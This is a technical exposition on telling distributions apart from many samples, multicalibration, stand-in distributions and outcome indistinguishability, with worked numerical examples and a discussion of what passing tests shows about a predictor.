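One head is enough to tell the coins in the top row apart. For the others, the best test counts heads and needs many flips to distinguish them reliably.

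The last column predicts the difference. The squared Hellinger distance between D₀ and D₁ is 1 minus the sum of √(D₀(x)·D₁(x)) over all x. For k independent samples, that sum is the k-th power of its value for one sample. So if δ is the Hellinger distance for one sample, the best advantage with k samples lies between 1 − e^(−kδ²) and √(2kδ²). A substantial advantage therefore requires about 1/δ² samples, which is roughly 20 for the coins in the top row and 200 for the others.

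### Why limited tests are harder

The pairing argument fails for limited tests because D₀ and D₁ may look similar to them without overlapping. Take the 1,000 inputs again, with tests that use only the group. Let D₀ be uniform on 400 inputs, 200 from each group, and let D₁ be uniform on 500 other inputs, 200 from A and 300 from B. The two distributions share no inputs, so a sample from D₀ can never equal a sample from D₁, and an unlimited test is always right after one sample. A test that uses only the group has an advantage of 0.1, because B has probability 0.5 under D₀ and 0.6 under D₁.

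Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's hybrid argument gives a valid bound. It starts with k samples from D₀ and replaces them one at a time with samples from D₁. If a test has advantage a, at least one of the k replacements changes its average output by a/k or more. Fixing the other k − 1 samples at their most favourable values gives a one-sample test that is no larger and has advantage at least a/k. That advantage is at most d, so a is at most kd. For d = 0.1 the bound is trivial from k = 10 onwards, because an advantage is never more than 1.

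Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin proved the sharper bound 1 − (1 − d)^k + ε for limited tests in 2008, and Nathan Geier improved its parameters in 2022. The bound applies only to circuits that are smaller than those in the one-sample assumption by a factor polynomial in k and 1/ε. Like the bound for unlimited tests, it gives 0.88 for every pair with d = 0.1 when k = 20, including the pair on the 1,000 inputs. For these tests, 20 samples from that pair are like 20 flips of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, so the true value is 0.34.

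### Replacing both distributions

Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, found a description that fits each pair. For any D₀ and D₁, any circuit size s and any ε > 0, there are two stand-ins, M₀ and M₁. Let t be the total variation distance between k samples from M₀ and k samples from M₁. Then, for every k,

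- no circuit of size s tells D₀ from M₀, or D₁ from M₁, with advantage above ε on one sample,
- no circuit of size s tells k samples of D₀ from k samples of D₁ with advantage above t + 2kε, and
- some circuit of size O(sk/ε⁶), plus a polynomial in k/ε, does so with advantage at least t − 2kε.

Limited tests can therefore distinguish the original distributions roughly as well as unlimited tests can distinguish the stand-ins. The upper bound follows from the hybrid argument. Replacing all k samples from D₀ with samples from its stand-in changes a limited test's advantage by at most ε, as does replacing all k samples from D₁, and no test can have an advantage above t on the stand-ins.

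The theorem also gives a bound similar to Geier's. Suppose circuits of the larger size have advantage at most d on one sample. The third statement with k = 1 shows that the distance between M₀ and M₁ is at most d + 2ε, so t is at most 1 − (1 − d − 2ε)^k. With d = 0.1, k = 20 and ε = 0.001, circuits of size s have advantage at most 0.92, a little worse than 0.88. Geier's version loses less in circuit size and also covers efficient algorithms that handle all input lengths.

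Geier's bound has no counterpart to the Hellinger estimate, but the stand-ins give one. Marcussen and colleagues define the pseudo-Hellinger distance δ as the smallest Hellinger distance between two distributions that circuits of size s cannot tell from D₀ and D₁, respectively, with advantage above ε. Limited tests then need about 1/δ² samples. On the 1,000 inputs, δ² is 0.005, so they again need about 200 samples.

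A second form of the theorem keeps D₁ as it is and replaces only D₀, at the cost of a larger circuit, of size about sk/ε¹². It is useful when D₁ is uniform and the question is how many samples reveal that D₀ is not. The number depends on the Rényi entropy of order 1/2,

2·log₂ Σ √M₀(x).

Entropy is largest, at log₂ |X|, for the uniform distribution. If the stand-in with the highest entropy falls short of this maximum by a small amount r, about 1/r samples are needed to tell the distribution from uniform. The paper's definition uses the stand-in with the lowest entropy, but that cannot be right, because the uniform distribution itself has low-entropy stand-ins, such as a random choice from a long fixed list of strings, and no number of samples distinguishes the uniform distribution from itself.

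### Guessing where a sample came from

To build the stand-ins, we draw x from D₀ or D₁ with equal probability, as in the dense model theorem for pieces, and take as the target the probability that x came from D₁,

g(x) = D₁(x)/(D₀(x) + D₁(x)).

The multicalibration theorem gives a low-complexity partition into about 1/ε pieces, and g looks constant to the tests on each piece. To sample from M₀, we choose a piece P with probability D₀(P), then draw x from the equal mixture of D₀ and D₁, conditioned on x lying in P. To sample from M₁, we choose P with probability D₁(P) instead and draw x in the same way.

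On a piece P where g averages v, the earlier lemma shows that no test distinguishes D₀ conditioned on P from D₁ conditioned on P by more than ε/(v(1 − v)). A share v of the mixture on P comes from D₁, so no test distinguishes the mixture from D₀ there by more than ε/(1 − v). This bound can be large when v is close to 1, but the probability that D₀ gives a point in P is only 2(1 − v) times the mixture's. The factor 1 − v therefore cancels, and the errors over all large pieces add up to at most 2ε. Pieces too small for the theorem to cover add another error of order ε.

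M₀ and M₁ are identical within each piece, so the only useful information about a sample is which piece contains it. The best test looks up the ratio D₁(P)/D₀(P) for the piece P containing each of the k samples, multiplies the ratios, and outputs "D₁" if the product exceeds 1. It evaluates the partition k times and uses a table with about 1/ε entries. The test performs exactly as well on the original distributions, because D₀ gives every piece the same probability as M₀, and D₁ gives every piece the same probability as M₁.

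On the 1,000 inputs, the pieces are A and B, with ratios 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. With 20 samples, the product of their ratios exceeds 1 when at least 12 of them are in B. This happens with probability 0.60 under D₁ and 0.25 under D₀, so the advantage is 0.34.

The hardcore lemma also yields stand-ins, but they give the right answer only for one sample. In the example, let H contain every input that D₀ or D₁ can produce, except 40 of D₀'s inputs in A and 50 of D₁'s inputs in B. Each distribution gives H probability 0.9, and no test that sees only the group can tell them apart on H. Replacing both by their average on H leaves two stand-ins at distance 0.1, which is correct for one sample. But the stand-ins have no inputs in common outside H, so an unlimited test can tell them apart as soon as one sample falls there. Its advantage on 20 samples is therefore 0.88. The actual tests cannot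 do this, because they cannot recognise the 90 inputs outside H.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough

The circuits in the theorem's third statement are about k/ε⁶ times larger than those in the second. The exponent 6 comes from multicalibration, which must control every piece whose probability is at least ε². Dwork and Tankala reduce the factor to about k/ε² by using calibrated multiaccuracy, which applies the tests only to the whole domain.

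Let h be a predictor for g with both properties. Draw x from the equal mixture, then a label that is 1 with probability h(x). M₁ is the distribution of x given the label 1, and M₀ the distribution given the label 0. If h is the average of g on each piece of a partition, these are the same stand-ins as before. In general, M₁(x) is close to 2h(x) times the mixture's probability of x, and D₁(x) is exactly 2g(x) times it. The average of a test f over D₁ therefore differs from its average over M₁ by about

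2·E[f·(g − h)],

which multiaccuracy bounds by 2ε. No division by v is needed, and no test has to be applied piece by piece.

The test on k samples outputs "D₁" if the product of the values h(x) exceeds the product of the values 1 − h(x). If all the samples but one are fixed, the test outputs "D₁" exactly when h at the remaining sample exceeds some threshold. Calibration ensures that h exceeds such a threshold with nearly the same probability under the original distribution as under its stand-in, so the test works on real samples too.

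Multiaccuracy alone would not be enough. If h were 0 or 1 at random, like the coin predictor on group A, M₀ and M₁ would have no inputs in common, so their distance would be 1. But real samples with h(x) = 1 would be about as likely to come from D₀ as from D₁.

A small drawback of the improvement is that the stand-ins depend on k, because the calibration tolerance is (ε/k)^10. Marcussen and colleagues' stand-ins work for every k at once. Calibration calls no tests, and the tiny tolerance affects only the part of the circuit that does arithmetic.

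When only one distribution may change, Dwork and Tankala use a new construction that draws x from D₁ with probability ε and from D₀ otherwise. This mixture is so close to D₀ that D₀ does not need to be replaced. The tests must hold to the stricter tolerance ε², which gives a factor of about k/ε⁴ instead of k/ε¹².

### How small the tolerance has to be

In Dwork and Tankala's theorems, the error on k samples is kε on each side. An advantage is between 0 and 1, so the theorems give no information once k reaches 1/ε. The lower bound also gives no information when the distance t is below kε. Estimating the advantage of 0.34 to within 0.02 with 20 samples requires ε = 0.001, which makes the factor k/ε² equal to 20 million.

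Distributions that differ only slightly need a much smaller tolerance ε, because telling them apart takes more samples and the error adds up across samples. For example, it takes around 10,000 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one. With k = 10,000 and ε = 0.00001, the total error is 0.1 and the factor k/ε² is 10¹⁴, while the factor k/ε⁶ would be 10³⁴.

Cryptographers usually let s grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, while k is polynomial. They can then choose ε = 1/s, which makes kε negligible, and the larger circuits still have size polynomial in s.

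### Closing the gap in size

Even with calibrated multiaccuracy, a gap remains, and the ability of tests to distinguish the distributions can change greatly within it. Let D₁ produce pairs (x, g(x)), where x is a random string and g is one of the hash functions used against small predictors, and let D₀ produce the same pairs with the last bit flipped. Circuits of size s then have advantage at most 0.1 on one sample, while a circuit about n times larger is always right. If k/ε² exceeds n, the inequalities allow the distance between M₀ and M₁ to be anywhere from roughly 0.1, or less, up to 1.

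Dwork and Tankala remove the gap with supersimulators, which are predictors that pass tests larger than themselves. The product test computes h on all k samples, so it is about k times as large as h. If h passes all tests of that size, both bounds hold for the same circuit size s′. If t is the distance for the new stand-ins, the best advantage of circuits of size s′ on k samples lies between t − kε and t + kε.

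The size s′ is at least s but otherwise depends on D₀ and D₁, so the theorem may describe attackers much larger than the ones a reader cares about. For the hash functions, a suitable s′ may be smaller or larger than the size at which circuits can compute g.

The upper limit on s′ is also very large, s·k^(O(1/ε²)), because each failed test can multiply the size by about k and there may be on the order of 1/ε² failures. The table gives the factors for k = 20 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

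| Method | Larger size, relative to s | k = 20, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | k/ε⁶ | 2·10¹⁹ |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | k/ε² | 2·10⁷ |
| Supersimulators (one size for both bounds) | up to k^(1/ε²) | up to 10^(1.3 million) |

Since kε must be below 1, the exponent 1/ε² is always more than k². Supersimulators are therefore useful only for a fixed number of samples, and only when those samples are very long. With the values in the table, the limit on s′ is about 2^(4.3 million). For samples shorter than about 4 million bits, a circuit within that limit can run the best unlimited test, so the theorem holds trivially, with D₀ and D₁ as their own stand-ins.

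## What passing the tests shows about a predictor

Suppose that F consists of all circuits of size up to s, and that a predictor p passes every test in F, so that no test in F distinguishes p from the truth. The regularity lemma gives an argument that p need not be a powerful predictor.

1. For every target g, some predictor h of size O(s/ε²) passes every test in F.
2. Each test outputs 1 equally often, to within ε, on real outcomes and on outcomes drawn from h. The same is true of p, so no test in F tells p from h with an advantage above 2ε.
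3. The test results for p are therefore almost exactly the results that h would produce.
4. So the results cannot show that p is larger than O(s/ε²).

If s = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, then s/ε² is 1 million, and the tests cannot rule out that p has that size or smaller.

Passing the tests does not show that p has a small circuit, because the target itself passes every test, however large its circuit.

The bound in step 1 also covers all targets at once, and the smallest passing predictor for a particular target may be much larger or smaller than a general rule would suggest. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and the tests are all those of size up to 10¹⁵. If g is one of the hash functions that Trevisan and colleagues used against small predictors, and its circuit just fits within the tests' size limit, then every passing predictor has size at least about 10¹³, ignoring logarithmic factors. But if g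 is a completely random function, the constant prediction 1/2 almost certainly passes all these tests, even at ε = 0.001. The predictor's size can therefore be inferred from a pass only by someone who already knows a good deal about g.

### Four levels of access

The argument also depends on what information the tests use. Dwork and colleagues introduced outcome indistinguishability and defined four levels of it. In their example, a medical board audits a program's survival estimates. At the first level, the board sees only patient files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's estimates for those patients. At the third, it can also request estimates for any other patient, and at the fourth, it has the program's code.

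The table gives the size of some passing predictor at each level. The last column assumes ε = 0.1 and omits smaller factors.

| Level | What a test can use besides the input and outcome | Size of a passing predictor | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | O(s/ε²) | about 100·s |
| Sample access | the prediction for that input | O(s/ε²) | about 100·s |
| Oracle access | predictions for up to q inputs of its choice | s·q^(O(1/ε²)) | about 10⁴⁴·s for q = 10 |
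| Code access | the predictor's circuit | n^(2^(O(1/ε²))) | about n^(8.6 billion) |

The last row allows tests whose size is a fixed power of the predictor's size, and its figure is for the square.

Tests with no access to the predictions amount to multiaccuracy, so the predictor that flips a coin between 0 and 1 for each input in group A passes them. It fails tests with sample access, which are also given the prediction for each input. One such test outputs 1 when the input is in A, the prediction is 1 and the outcome is 1. It outputs 1 on 12.5% of the 1,000 inputs with real outcomes, and on 25% with outcomes drawn from the predictor.

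Passing tests with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration for a closely related class of tests, but the tolerances differ. Suppose we want predictions to be right on average to within α inside every group, for every predicted value that is not too rare there. If the smallest group has share γ and there are m predicted values, the conversion by Dwork and colleagues uses tests with tolerance ε = α²γ/m. With α = γ = 0.1 and m = 10, ε is 0.0001 and the factor 1/ε² is 100 million.

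Oracle access to the predictor lets a test compare predictions across inputs. When the tests are circuits, this access helps only through queries that depend on the input being tested. Any short summary a test could get from queries made before that input arrives is already built into some other circuit of the same size.

The correction method gives a passing predictor at every level. A test that queries the predictor cannot run until a predictor exists, so each round runs the tests on the current predictor. Any test that succeeds supplies the next correction. As before, there are at most 33 corrections at ε = 0.1.

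Each correction enlarges the circuit, because the corrected predictor runs the test twice, once for each possible outcome, and needs a copy of the old predictor for every query the test makes. With q = 10 queries, each correction multiplies the size by about 21.

When the tests can read the predictor's code, the size a predictor needs to pass them depends on how much of that code they can process. If the tests have size at most s plus about the square root of the predictor's size, some predictor of size O(s/ε⁴) passes them. If their size may be any fixed power of the predictor's size, Dwork and Tankala call a predictor that passes them a supersimulator.

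### When small tests prove great strength

For tests that can make queries, Dwork and colleagues give evidence that a large increase in size is unavoidable. If so, step 1 of the argument fails at this level, and passing small tests can prove that a predictor is far more powerful than the tests.

Their construction assumes that counting the k-cliques in a graph with N points takes time of order N^(αk) for some constant α > 0, where a k-clique is a set of k points that are all joined to one another. The inputs are graphs, sorted into parts. In the first part, the outcome is a bit computed from the number of triangles in the graph. In the next part, it is computed from the number of 4-cliques, and so on up to k-cliques.

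1. One test counts triangles itself and checks the outcome. To pass, the predictor must get most graphs in the first part right.
2. Another test checks the part with 4-cliques, without time to count them directly. Every 4-clique that contains a given point consists of that point and a triangle among its neighbours. So the test gets the triangle counts for N smaller graphs from the predictor, adds them up and divides by 4.
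3. The predictor may be wrong on some graphs. The test therefore replaces each question with several randomised ones and combines the answers, which corrects occasional errors. A standard technique recovers the counts from the single bits.
4. A predictor that passes this test can answer questions about 4-cliques, and the next test uses those answers to count 5-cliques. The same step repeats up to k.

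Each test runs in time about N³ and makes about N queries, but at tolerance 1/(100k) every passing predictor needs time about N^(αk). If α were 1/2 and k were 100, that time would be about N⁵⁰.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that anyone who audits the risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the algorithm, because historical predictions are not enough. The theorem shows that queries can make small tests much stronger, which supports this conclusion in principle. But it relies on an unproved assumption about cliques and on a target whose answers for some inputs help to check others. The theorem does not show how much auditors would learn by querying an actual risk score.

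### Comparing losses

If the tests cannot query the predictor, passing them shows very little about its accuracy. Five predictors for the 1,000 inputs pass every test that depends only on the group, with ε = 0. The last column of the table shows which of them still pass when the tests also receive the prediction and the tolerance is 0.01.

| Predictor | Squared error | Passes with sample access? |
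|---|---|---|
| the true outcomes | 0 | yes |
| 0.95 on 500 inputs, 0.45 on the rest | 0.148 | no |
| 0.5 on A, 0.9 on B | 0.17 | yes |
| coin flip between 0 and 1 on A, 0.9 on B | 0.295 | no |
| reversed truth on A, 0.9 on B | 0.545 | no |

Tests with sample access rule out three of the five predictors. Of the remaining two, one predicts every outcome exactly and the other uses only the group. Their squared errors are 0 and 0.17, so anyone with new cases and their outcomes can tell them apart by estimating these errors. The cases have to be new because a predictor that stored past outcomes would also have an error of 0 on those.

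A comparison of losses is itself a test, but one that uses the rival predictor. Suppose p has a squared error lower than h's by Δ. Expanding the squares gives

Δ = 2·E[(p − h)·(g − h)] − E[(p − h)²],

so the function p − h is a test that h fails by at least Δ/2. In the example, p equals g, and h fails by 0.17. The group-only predictor still passes every test in F because p − h is not in F.

This also shows when a low loss implies that a predictor is large. Suppose h passes all tests of size up to s′ with tolerance ε, including tests with negative values. If the loss of p is more than 2ε below that of h, the test p − h must be larger than s′, so p has size at least about s′ minus the size of h. The bound is nontrivial only if s′ is larger than the size of h.

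The hash functions are such a case, with the constant 1/2 as h. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a predictor whose squared error is below 1/4 by γ has correlation at least 2γ with the outcomes. Circuits of size S have correlation at most 0.1 with the hash function, so any predictor with squared error below 0.2 must be larger than about S. Without a proof that small circuits fail, a low loss shows only that p contains information about the outcomes that h lacks.

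A high loss is harder to interpret. Suppose the outcomes in the example were truly random, with probability 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. The group-only predictor would then give the true probabilities, and no predictor could have an expected squared error below 0.17. If each file occurs only once, the records would look the same as in the original example. Finding a better predictor would rule out this kind of randomness, but failing to find one would not confirm it.

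Dwork and colleagues study a test of whether a predictor is close to the true probabilities. The test outputs 0 with probability |y − v|, where y is the real outcome and v is either the true probability or the predicted one. A predictor passes with tolerance ε if the probability that the test outputs 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases, so the test compares average absolute errors. If the true probabilities are within τ of 0 or 1 on average, a predictor that passes is within 4τ + ε of the truth on average. In the example τ is 0, and the group-only predictor fails badly because its average absolute error is 0.34, compared with 0 for the true probabilities. In general, though, nobody can run this test, because nobody observes the true probabilities.

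Many familiar tests of forecasters cannot tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones, even when the true probabilities are available. Checking calibration over many cases is one such test, because every truthful forecaster is very likely to pass. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a test accepts all truthful forecasters with nearly the same probability, then comparing the predictor with the true probabilities gives the test no more power than sample access does, apart from a factor of 3 in the tolerance.

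Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that, for any test truthful forecasters are likely to pass, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process behind the outcomes can be just as likely to pass. Squared error avoids this difficulty because truthful forecasters do not all get the same score. A truthful forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin flip has squared error 0.25, while a truthful forecast of 1 for a certain event has squared error 0.

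### Competing with every function in the class

The functions in F may seem to be natural rivals for such a comparison. But a calibrated predictor that passes the tests already does about as well as any of them. To see this for squared error, replace p with a function f from F in the formula for Δ. Then f beats h by at most

2·E[f·(g − h)] − 2·E[h·(g − h)].

Multiaccuracy bounds the first average by ε₁ and calibration bounds the second by ε₂, so no f in F beats h by more than 2(ε₁ + ε₂).

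Multicalibration extends this to a wide range of losses. Casacuberta and colleagues describe a 2022 result that every multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex losses with bounded slope. The rule that turns a prediction into an action depends only on the loss. For squared error, the rule outputs the prediction itself, while for absolute error it outputs 1 instead of 0.9 on group B, which lowers the loss there from 0.18 to 0.1.

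Matching the best function's correlation with the outcomes, as in agnostic learning, is a special case, for which calibrated multiaccuracy is already enough.

Multicalibration, unlike calibrated multiaccuracy, also protects against a rival who may choose a different function from F for each predicted value. The predictor with values 0.95 and 0.45 has a squared error of 0.148, but choosing one function from F for the inputs with prediction 0.95 and another for the rest lowers the error to 0.125.

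A predictor can therefore match every function in F on many losses at once just by passing the tests, and it can beat them all with little more computation than they use. Suppose F contains every function that depends only on the group and every function that depends only on the earlier flag. The flag marks 100 inputs in B, including all 50 of B's inputs with outcome 0. The best function of the group has squared error 0.17, and the best function of the flag has 0.206. The multicalibrated predictor from the earlier merging example predicts 0.5 for A and the flagged inputs and 1 for the other 400 inputs in B. Its squared error is 0.15, lower than that of any function in F, and it makes only two calls to functions in F.

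A multicalibrated predictor is a better benchmark, but a predictor that beats it may still need little computation. In the earlier example with two random bits, the outcome is 1 when the bits differ. If each function in F reads only one bit, the constant prediction 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated and has a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that reads both bits can have an error of 0.

### Conditions on a pass

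A predictor passes only with respect to a class F of tests that was fixed before the predictor was built. An examiner who knows g and chooses the test afterwards can fail any predictor that differs much from g. The test that equals 1 where h is too low and −1 where it is too high has a gap equal to the average of |g − h|, which is 0.34 for the group-only predictor. With code access, the tests can depend on the predictor, but their maximum size must still be fixed in advance.

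The class of tests also depends on what the records contain. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine who will repay a loan. If the lender adds new information to the records, the tests can use it, and a predictor that used to pass may fail. The correction method can then continue from the old predictor. The predictor's squared error, measured against the probabilities that generate the outcomes, falls with every correction, so the limit of 33 corrections at ε = 0.1 applies to the total across all additions to the records.

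The guarantee also bounds an average over one distribution of inputs, D. Suppose the inputs come instead from a distribution D′ that has density δ in D, while g stays the same. The average of f·(g − h) under D′ equals its average under D after multiplying f by the ratio D′(x)/D(x), which is at most 1/δ. If F contains f multiplied by δ times this ratio, the error under D′ is at most ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1. If the ratio is too complicated for F, the theorem gives no bound on the error under D′.

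Examiners who look at many cases together can detect differences that a test on one case misses, so passing single-case tests protects against those examiners only if the tolerance is much stricter.

The tests also require observed outcomes. A lender does not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the tests can check predictions only for applicants who got loans. Predictions of five-year survival cannot be fully checked for five years.

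Finally, a small passing predictor exists by step 1, but people usually have to find one from data. If g is a pseudorandom function and F contains both g and 1 − g, no efficient algorithm can find one from records alone. Anyone who presents a passing predictor for such a g must have had the secret key, some other information about g, or an enormous amount of computation. The pass does not show that the predictor is large, since g itself is small.
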